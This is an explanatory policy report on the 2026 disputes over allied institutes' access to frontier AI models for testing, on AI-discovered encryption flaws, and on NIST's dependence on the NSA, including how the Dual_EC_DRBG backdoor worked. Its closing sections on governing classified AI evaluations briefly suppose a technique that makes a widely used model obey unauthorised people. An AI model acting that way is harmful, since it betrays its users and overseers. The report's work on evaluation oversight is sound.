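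Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had added safeguards and, according to IT Pro, offered the US government expanded early access to its models. The US government therefore came out of the dispute with a better view of future models, while Britain is not known to have gained anything.

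### Did allied institutes lose access?

The British institute probably lost access to both models for those 18 days, but nobody has confirmed it. Most of its staff are foreign nationals under American law, the order had no published exception for testers, and the government's request for one failed. But testers often have separate access arrangements from ordinary customers, and Anthropic's statement covered only customers. If the institute did lose access, it had regained it by August, when the British test that went wrong included Mythos 5.

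There is no sign that the other allied institutes had special access. Testers in Tokyo and Paris lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

British access became a problem again in September. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute, although similar American organisations had received it. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched three more models. Kelly (2026), citing Politico, reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with the British until American authorities had tested them.

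| 2026 | Model | British institute's access |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Tested |
| 12 to 30 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Probably suspended |
| About the end of August | GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | None before release |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly none before release |
| By 12 October | Latest models | Testing resumed |

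A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The second claim is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra, which the Cabinet Office says the institute tested before release. American testers may already have finished testing it.

*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report carried in Deccan Chronicle, gives a better reason for the request. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. That could justify a short delay. But both companies had released their models by the time the request became public, so British testers could presumably use them like any other customer. They still lacked time to test before the launch and access to the reduced-safeguard models that make a test worth running.

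The administration then changed its mind, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share unreleased models with Britain. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) interprets this as a softer stance on international safety work. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes. It also says Mythos 5.1 was withheld because of the American request. That would explain why Anthropic treated the institute differently from before, though Anthropic has not confirmed it.

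Britain and the United States had shared intercepted messages for eighty years under the UKUSA arrangements, but this did not protect Britain from these restrictions. The arrangements bind signals intelligence agencies and give a civilian institute no claim on a private company's product, and the officials who restricted access worked for the Commerce Department and the White House. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, suggested after the June order that worse restrictions might follow as governments came to treat AI development as a security matter.

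### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The intelligence route worked better for Britain in December. Tests of unreleased models revealed the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December. The flaws are in the mathematics, so an ordinary software update can't repair them and users have to replace the affected methods.

The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The NSA and the US institute had been receiving warnings since the summer. The public heard nothing until 2 December, when the NSA reported that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some systems in current use. It urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, new methods designed to resist quantum computers. These methods rest on different mathematics from the flawed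 ones.

Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC told journalists the next day that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He called the discovery new and valid, but would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". The British agency knew enough to vouch for the finding but, in keeping with author's control, left its American source to decide what else to reveal.

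The briefing was still useful because Whitehouse confirmed that the NSA's warning was unrelated to research Anthropic had published two days earlier. That research described a theoretical quantum attack against the new post-quantum methods. Many people could reasonably have thought the NSA was referring to it, and might have concluded that the recommended replacement was the broken part.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that by 5 December the confusion had unsettled financial markets, and that American officials and the companies coordinated their statements to calm people. The companies will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

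There is a good case for withholding the mathematics, because replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and anyone who had stored other people's traffic could use a published attack immediately. The case for withholding the names of the affected algorithms is weaker but not negligible, since a rival who knew them would know where to look.

Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is broken, have brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC still asks British organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Readers without the details can learn something from this difference, but it doesn't prove that the official date is too late, because large AI companies are attractive targets and can move faster than a county council.

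### Who was left out

Britain is the only foreign country publicly known to have received a secret briefing. Others may have received one too, since such briefings are not announced and the British one became public only when Whitehouse mentioned it.

| | International Network | Five Eyes | Publicly known briefing on the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | From the companies |
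| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | From its American partner |
| Australia and Canada | Yes | Yes | None |
| New Zealand | No | Yes | None |
| France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea | Yes | No | None |
| Kenya and the European Union | Yes | No | None |
| China | No | No | None |

Some countries outside the alliance are closer to it than others. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden list about thirty governments with narrower NSA partnerships, including France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The NSA could have warned all four privately. Kenya is not on the list. The European Union has no signals intelligence agency of its own, so its AI Office would depend on a member government that had received the warning and was allowed to share it.

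The outsiders' loss in December was limited because the remedy is public. NIST published its post-quantum standards in 2024, anyone can use them, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect those standards. A bank in Nairobi can follow the same general advice as one in London, but it can't tell which of its systems to replace first. That matters a good deal if it can afford to replace only some of them.

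Countries that use their own cryptography have a harder problem. South Korea has national encryption standards and has chosen its own post-quantum designs. The companies' reassurance covers only NIST's standards. Korean mathematicians may be able to work out whether their designs share the flaw, but they would first have to know what it is.

Outsiders lose more when the subject is AI models themselves. The Japanese and Singaporean institutes can test a released model in their own languages, but they have no publicly known right to see what the NSA found before the model's release. They also cannot check a warning that comes without evidence. Over time, this gives them good reason to develop their own models or use open Chinese ones that no foreign ministry can switch off. Similarly, Stan wrote in June that the refusal strengthened Britain's case for alternatives under national control.

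The alliance loses information too. Its members all work mainly in English, and in the July 2025 test, safety varied between languages in ways that were hard to predict. If Kenyan testers discover that a model will help with fraud in Kiswahili, the Network is the natural place to report it, but they will be less inclined to do so if they never get anything useful back.

China signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023 but never joined the Network, and the June export order named its military intelligence as a threat. American officials were not going to tell Beijing about broken encryption. But Anthropic warned in its statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". A Chinese company may find the same weaknesses, and Chinese rules in force since 2021 require companies to report software flaws to the state within 48 hours. Each government could then know about the same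 weaknesses without knowing whether the other did. The Network cannot help with this while China is outside it.

### American interests and the Manchester Compact

The United States has always treated the Network as a place to pursue its national interests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the American institute takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating for American interests. This follows from Lutnick's 2025 instruction to guard against burdensome foreign regulation.

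So far the instruction has been compatible with technical work. The Network's guide builds openly on a NIST draft, which suits an institute that wants American methods to become the global standard. But a footnote in the guide also refers to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. American officials are therefore helping to write methods that European regulators can use on American companies. They might not mind, because a company would rather face one common method than several. Trouble would start if the Network tried to say which results were too dangerous.

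Britain wants to go further, with an agreement among governments called the Manchester Compact. Andy Burnham announced the plan on 30 November 2026 and intends to pursue it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments have not yet agreed on a text.

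The G20 would bring China into the discussion, along with India, Brazil and the EU. Neither Singapore nor Kenya is a full member, although both have done a fair amount of the Network's practical work. The G20 also decides by consensus, so one large member can weaken or block a text. President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and presided in Washington as AI companies signed a voluntary accord. Butcher expects the two governments to clash over regulation even with British testing restored. A compact of broad principles might get American support, but one that gave foreign inspectors a right to see unreleased models almost certainly would not.

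Disclosure is likely to be the difficult part for Britain as well. Three days after announcing the plan, the British government was keeping an American secret about the world's encryption, as its intelligence agreements required. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that Burnham's office agreed with the NSA's assessment and described the danger as neither imminent nor pervasive. Britain could hardly have told the rest of the G20 much more without American consent.

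The compact could allow for this by asking governments to disclose that a risk exists, what kinds of system it affects and what people should do, while letting them keep the method secret. In December the public learned two of these things, that a risk existed and what to do about it, within days of each other but months after the discovery. A deadline for telling other governments would help Japan or Kenya more than another statement of principle, but the NSA would find it much harder to accept.

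## NIST and the NSA in cryptographic standards as a precedent

NIST has relied on the NSA for advice about cryptography since the 1970s. This is the closest precedent for a civilian AI institute depending on an intelligence agency. In the best-known cases, the NSA strengthened one standard but kept its key short, almost certainly put a backdoor in another, and was under suspicion for 26 years, probably unfairly, over a third standard.

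### The legal duty to consult

NIST writes cryptographic standards for federal computer systems that don't handle national security information. Federal agencies must follow the standards, and companies and foreign governments adopt many of them by choice. Under the U.S. Code, NIST must consult the NSA and several other agencies as it develops them. The stated aims are to avoid duplicated work and to keep civilian standards compatible with those for secret systems. The U.S. Code also gives the NSA at least one seat on the board that advises NIST on information security.

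*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) is the fullest public account of NIST's relationship with the NSA. It is a review by NIST's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, and includes separate reports by seven experts. One of them, Ron Rivest of MIT, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, wrote that NIST had "just a handful of cryptographers", while the NSA had more than any other organisation in the world.

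NIST is free to reject the NSA's advice, but a 1989 agreement made this less clear. The two agencies set up a working group, each choosing half its members, to examine new security techniques before the public saw them. If they couldn't settle a disagreement within 60 days, either agency could take it to the defence and commerce secretaries, and it could go as far as the president. NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved. Edward Felten of Princeton, another of the seven experts, thought this would have been inappropriate if treated as a veto. The agencies dropped the escalation clause in 2010 but kept the advance review.

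### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, wanted a public encryption method for unclassified government data. IBM offered a design based on its Lucifer cipher, and the bureau asked the NSA to examine it. The resulting Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977 worried outside cryptographers because its key had 56 bits instead of Lucifer's 128, and because its S-boxes, the tables that scramble the data, had been changed without explanation.

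The new S-boxes turned out to be stronger than the ones they replaced, though many people had suspected that they hid a weakness. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a technique that looks for patterns in how a cipher treats pairs of similar messages. DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith of IBM explained in 1994 that the designers had known about the technique twenty years earlier and had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. It is still slightly unclear how to divide the credit between the NSA and IBM, but Felten counts the S-boxes among the NSA's helpful advice.

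The short key is harder to defend. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and removing one bit halves the work of trying them all. Thomas Johnson wrote in an internal NSA history, since declassified, that the agency had wanted 48 bits and accepted 56 as a compromise. Steve Lipner of Microsoft, also one of the seven experts, noted that a short key made the cipher easier to build with the chips of the time. Felten knew of no technical justification, because a 64-bit version would have been just as fast. NIST had no written record of the decision.

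Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the same panel, worked backwards from the growth in computing power and estimated that a 56-bit key would have been adequate only until 1977, the year the standard came out. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. NIST did not withdraw the standard until the mid-2000s.

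Both changes would have suited an agency that wanted DES to resist clever attacks by foreign governments but still be breakable with a very large computer of its own. For well over a decade outsiders could not tell which part of the NSA's advice had helped them, because the agency kept its reasons secret.

NIST's next few standards did little to reduce the suspicion. In the early 1990s it endorsed a system that would let the police decrypt telephone calls with a court order, using a master key whose parts were held by government agencies, including NIST. The cipher was secret, and the private sector refused to use it. Trust recovered when NIST chose the successor to DES through an open international competition, which two Belgian cryptographers won in 2000.

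### The backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys. Computers usually take a small amount of real randomness and use a formula to stretch it into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who can predict the sequence can work out the keys, however good the cipher is. In 2006 NIST published four such formulas, two of which came from the NSA, including the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, or Dual_EC_DRBG.

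An elliptic curve is a set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Mathematicians have a rule for adding two points on the curve to get a third, so they can multiply a point *Q* by a whole number *s* by repeatedly adding *Q* to itself. A computer can do this quickly even when *s* has 77 digits, but someone who knows the points *Q* and *sQ* has no feasible way to find an *s* that large.

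The standard gives two fixed points, *P* and *Q*. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, called its state, and at each step calculates

$$\text{output} = \text{the last 240 bits of } x(sQ), \qquad \text{next state} = x(sP)$$

Here *x*( ) is the first coordinate of a point, and this coordinate has 256 bits in the most discussed version. An observer who sees the output can't recover *s*, so the generator looks safe.

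Now suppose that the person who chose the two points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Then

$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$$

The attacker can multiply the point behind the output by *d* and get the point that contains the next state, without ever learning *s*.

The output leaves out 16 bits of the coordinate, so the attacker has to guess them. There are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possibilities, and about half of them don't match any point on the curve. For each of the others, the attacker calculates *y* from the curve's equation and multiplies the point by *d* to get a candidate for the next state. Two values of *y* satisfy the equation, but both lead to the same candidate. The attacker then checks which candidate correctly predicts the beginning of the next output. An ordinary computer can do this quickly, and afterwards the attacker can predict everything the generator produces until someone adds fresh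 randomness.

An attacker can often get the first output without breaking into anything, because a browser and a website openly exchange random numbers at the start of a secure connection, before generating their secret keys. In 2014 Stephen Checkoway and colleagues put their own points into several commercial products, so that they knew *d*, and showed that they could decrypt such connections. Decrypting a connection made with the most vulnerable product took a few seconds on a small group of computers.

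Whoever chooses the points can easily get *d* by picking a number *e*, publishing *Q* = *eP* and calculating *d* from *e*. Anyone else would need roughly 2¹²⁸ steps to find it, far beyond any existing computer, so nobody outside the NSA can prove whether the agency has *d*.

### How the backdoor got into the standard

Dual_EC_DRBG reached NIST through X9, the committee that writes technical standards for the American financial industry. In October 2004 NIST staff asked Cygnacom, a security company, where the algorithm's points had come from. According to Preneel, Cygnacom replied that the NSA had told it not to talk about this. In January 2005 two cryptographers, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, applied for a patent describing how someone could use such points as an "escrow key" and how to choose points that prevented it. X9's members therefore knew about the danger at least a year before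 NIST published its standard.

Researchers then found a second fault, a slight bias in the output that should have disqualified the generator. NIST could have corrected the bias by leaving out more bits. This would also have made the backdoor useless in practice, because an attacker would have had to guess 100 bits instead of 16. The NSA insisted that the correction was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that.

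NIST let companies generate their own points, but it recommended the NSA's and required products to include them to pass its validation programme. In 2014, NIST told the reviewers that it knew of nobody who had asked to validate different points.

At a cryptography conference in August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft gave a short talk showing how the backdoor would work, but were careful not to accuse NIST of planting it. After the security writer Bruce Schneier described the problem in *Wired* that November, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. Its staff later admitted that they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have a backdoor, rather than whether it had one.

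In September 2013 newspapers published documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden that described an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the algorithm Dual_EC_DRBG. It removed the algorithm from a new draft of the standard in April 2014 and published the final version without it in 2015.

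More than 50 validated products included Dual_EC_DRBG by then, though many probably never used it. The most important exception was BSAFE, a software library from the company RSA that other firms built into their own products. Some versions of BSAFE used the algorithm unless a programmer chose a different one. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made the algorithm the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

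Rivest thought it almost certain that the NSA had the secret number, and Felten thought it highly likely. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, treats it as an established fact. Lipner was more cautious and saw no clear sign of deliberate sabotage in the history that NIST had presented. The circumstantial evidence is very strong, since the NSA chose the points, refused to explain them, opposed the one correction that would have disabled the backdoor and had a programme for doing this kind of thing. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's director of research, called its failure to drop the algorithm after the 2007 talk "regrettable", but he did not say whether there was a backdoor.

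There is less evidence against NIST. Felten believed its staff had trusted the NSA in good faith. Preneel called NIST negligent but could not rule out that the NSA had pressured NIST's managers, because he had not seen the original records. NIST later published a large collection of emails, presentations and meeting notes from the period.

Rivest thought the design at least limited the damage, since only someone with the secret number could use the backdoor. Felten disagreed, because a software company or a malicious employee could substitute a different *Q* and gain the same power. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that an unknown intruder had made such a substitution in Juniper's version of Dual_EC_DRBG in 2012. Because the product already used the algorithm, the intruder needed to change only one constant and didn't need the NSA's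 secret number.

### The 2014 review and NIST's reforms

The experts who reviewed the episode in 2014 were impressed by the candour of NIST's staff. They found that NIST had lacked an expert on elliptic curves when it adopted the algorithm, kept poor records of objections and taken over much of X9's draft without enough scrutiny. Their main conclusion was that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA, which led to a weak standard (Computerworld, *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*).

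NIST (2015) replied to the recommendations the following February. The table also includes what it did later about elliptic curves.

| Recommendation | NIST's response |
|---|---|
| Remove Dual_EC_DRBG | Removal from the revised standard |
| Hire more cryptographers | A further $6 million for cryptography and related security work in the 2015 budget |
| Be able to assess and reject the NSA's advice | More experts, and a promise to revise the agreement with the NSA |
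| Put the NSA's comments on the public record | Publication of all comments on drafts, with exceptions for legal reasons |
| Publish an evaluation of each new standard | A general policy of doing so, with the same kind of exception |
| Hold open competitions where possible | Competitions where experts don't yet agree on the best method |
| Adopt written procedures and consider appeals | A seven-step process, with appeals about procedure only |
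| Generate new elliptic curves in public | A public consultation, and in 2023 the approval of curves that outside researchers had designed |

The final rules came out in March 2016 (NIST (2016)), and NIST promised to review them at least every five years. Nextgov's *NIST pledges 'global acceptability' in crypto standards* (2016) described them as part of an effort to rebuild trust. The cryptographer Tanja Lange had criticised a draft in *Comments on NISTIR 7977*, objecting that NIST mostly described how it already worked and never admitted that anything had to change.

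The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, and NIST could not change that through its own rules. Preneel would have preferred to end the requirement, and Congressman Alan Grayson proposed doing so. Most of the panel wanted NIST to keep asking for the NSA's advice but become strong enough to refuse it. This was more practical, since NSA staff had noticed weaknesses that nobody else had. In the 1990s, for example, they corrected an early NIST hashing standard (a method of making a short fingerprint of a file) without giving a reason, and outsiders later broke the original version before the corrected one.

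The biggest test of the reforms was the competition NIST began in 2016 to choose post-quantum standards. Outside researchers spent years attacking the 69 complete first-round entries. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke one of the finalists in a weekend on a laptop, and two Belgian researchers broke another candidate from the later rounds in about an hour. Neither became a standard. If the NSA had wanted a weak entry to win, the weakness would have had to escape hundreds of cryptographers who were trying to make their names by breaking entries.

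The competition did not end the distrust. Daniel Bernstein, one of the competitors, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA. In 2018 an international standards body rejected two NSA ciphers for small devices, although neither had a known backdoor. During the dispute that preceded the rejection, delegates from allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, said they did not trust the agency's motives.

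### The unexplained seeds of the NIST curves

The third case concerns a different set of elliptic curves, which NIST standardised in 2000 for digital signatures. The best known, P-256, helps to secure much of the web. The NSA supplied the curves. To make each one, it ran a starting number, called the seed, through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking output. It then used the output to set one of the curve's coefficients. The standard lists the seeds, so anyone can check that step, but for 26 years no public source correctly explained where the seeds came from.

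The hash function stops someone from choosing a weak curve and working back to a seed. But they could still try many seeds until one happened to produce a weak curve. Felten explained that if the NSA had known of a secret weakness in one curve out of every million, it would have had to try about a million seeds to find a weak curve. A designer can avoid the suspicion of having searched for a seed by using one that leaves no room for choice, such as the first digits of pi.

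The usual story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had generated the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves by hashing a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", then forgotten the exact words. Solinas died in 2023. That October, Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, publicised a reward for finding the sentence and reminded readers that the seeds were not the constants from Dual_EC_DRBG. That he had to explain the difference suggests how far distrust had spread from one standard to the other.

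Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a Claude model found the source of the curve seeds in less than half an hour. They came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator included with many operating systems, and not from a sentence. Whoever ran the generator had started it from the computer's clock. The program tried each block of 20 bytes as a seed and rejected those that gave unsuitable curves. The seed for P-256 was the 1,842nd block from a run started at 9:52 p.m. Maryland time on a Friday in August 1997.

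Valsorda (2026), who had offered the reward, confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by writing his own version of the program. He also calculated how much choice the NSA could have had. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the agency could have picked any of them, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have had only about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. Bernstein and Lange had described a way to exploit 70 bits of freedom, which is about a trillion times as many options.

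This makes a backdoor much less plausible, though it doesn't rule one out. A billion options would have been enough to hit a weakness as common as the one in Felten's example, but it is hard to believe that mathematicians around the world have missed such a common weakness in more than 25 years of research. It is also still unexplained why the program produces about twice as many suitable seeds as the NSA published. Valsorda suspects a bug or some extra use of the generator, and his figure of 16 curves makes generous allowance for the discrepancy. The finding is evidence only against sabotage, not against unintended flaws like those that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

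Most specialists had trusted the curves all along, but the experts of 2014 still had to spend time on the suspicion, Rivest recommended abandoning the curves as a precaution, and some software developers moved to Bernstein's rival design. The NSA could have prevented this by keeping a one-page note about the program in 1997. Valsorda would now recommend the NIST curves over Bernstein's design, though post-quantum methods are about to replace both.

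### How well the precedent fits AI testing

The AI institutes' position resembles NIST's in the early 2000s. NIST accepted the NSA's judgement of Dual_EC_DRBG because it had nobody who could challenge it, and the American AI institute can't match the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers. In both cases the NSA's reasons are secret. The NSA told NIST that it had generated the algorithm's two points in a secure, classified way. As Lipner observed, this might have been literally true, but it gave NIST nothing to check. An AI institute told by the NSA that a model is too dangerous to release is in much the same position.

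The NSA has the same mixed motives, since it defends networks and breaks into them. Ellen Richey, a Visa executive on the 2014 panel, argued that such a conflict of interest does damage even if nobody misbehaves, because outsiders can't be sure of that. The seeds are a good example.

The AI arrangement gives the NSA more formal authority than it has in cryptography. NIST decides on cryptographic standards and must consult the NSA, while EO 14409 leaves the decision on covered models to the NSA's director. In 2014, NIST's reviewers could cite a law that gave NIST the final word and tell it to use that power. The AI institute has no such law behind it. The Federation of American Scientists criticised the order for concentrating roles that were separate even in the Dual_EC_DRBG case. There, the NSA supplied the design and the constants, but a separate body had the formal power to reject them.

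The biggest difference between these cryptographic standards and a classified AI benchmark is that outsiders could inspect the standards, while only people with a clearance can inspect the benchmark. Shumow and Ferguson found the danger in Dual_EC_DRBG because the whole algorithm was public. Cryptographers could also study the S-boxes of DES for years until they discovered why they were good.

However, openness alone wasn't enough to get Dual_EC_DRBG withdrawn. NIST kept it for six years after the public warning, and withdrew it only after leaked documents exposed the NSA's motives. An AI institute that publishes everything but can't overrule its partner could have the same problem.

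A second difference makes the AI case less worrying. A cryptographic standard becomes part of the product, so a backdoor in it exposes all of the product's users, often for decades. A test normally stays outside the model, so even a bad benchmark doesn't give anyone secret access to the model's users, and the agency can replace it quickly without requiring people to change their software.

An agency's judgement does enter the product when a company retrains a model or builds a filter in response to the agency's findings. Anthropic, for example, built its nuclear classifier from a list of indicators that the government supplied. Such a filter is much less dangerous than a secret constant, because the company can read the list, test the filter on harmless conversations and change it. A filter that the agency supplied ready-made and refused to explain would be much closer to Dual_EC_DRBG.

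The NSA could also misuse its access in a way that has no close equivalent in the cryptographic cases. If its testers found a technique that made a widely used model obey unauthorised people, the agency could keep it secret, as it did with the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue, without having to influence a standard.

### Reforms that would carry over

Lipner's recommendation about classified evaluations fits AI testing best. He accepted that NIST might take a secret NSA evaluation into account, but wanted it to also publish an unclassified evaluation with consistent results. An AI institute could do the same by running its own open hacking tests on every model that the NSA tests in secret. The scores would not have to match exactly, but if the NSA called a model dangerous and its results on the open tests were mediocre, Congress and the developer would know to ask why.

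The rule on publishing comments would need some changes, because the NSA can't publish everything it tells an AI institute about a model. The institute could keep a dated public list of the tests and guidelines on which the agency had advised, with the full advice in a classified file. Felten and Preneel had to reconstruct NIST's decisions years later from incomplete records, and keeping these records would save a future reviewer much of that work.

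NIST's appeals process would work almost unchanged for AI testing, because it covers only whether officials followed their own procedure. A developer would not need to see the secret test questions to complain that the government had kept its model for 45 days instead of 30, or had applied a different threshold to a competitor. The government would first have to publish the procedure, but it has so far refused to publish the framework under EO 14409.

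Hiring would also help. In cryptography, Rivest suggested hiring two cryptographers for every standard, or about 40 in all. Hiring AI testers would cost more than hiring cryptographers did, because some testers would need security clearances, while academic cryptographers learn most of what they need from published work.

Open competitions would work for unclassified tests, but not for classified ones. An institute could invite researchers to submit hacking benchmarks, let others look for faults in them and adopt the ones that survived. It would still have to keep part of each question set private. The 2014 panel also wanted mathematical proofs of security, but nobody can yet prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

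The NSA could use a cryptographic technique to protect itself from suspicion. Before it tested a model, it could publish a hash of the file containing its questions, marking rules and threshold. If the file also included a long random number, the hash would reveal nothing about the contents. An inspector with a clearance could later confirm that nobody had changed the file after seeing the model's score. This wouldn't prove that the threshold was sensible, but it would take little effort and give the agency a record to rely on, rather than a mathematician's memory, if people asked questions twenty years later.

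Richey's proposal would be the hardest to adopt. She suggested that NIST might exclude people with a conflict of interest from the final decision on anything they had contributed. Applied to AI testing, this rule would take the decision on covered models away from the NSA's director, so the president would have to amend EO 14409.
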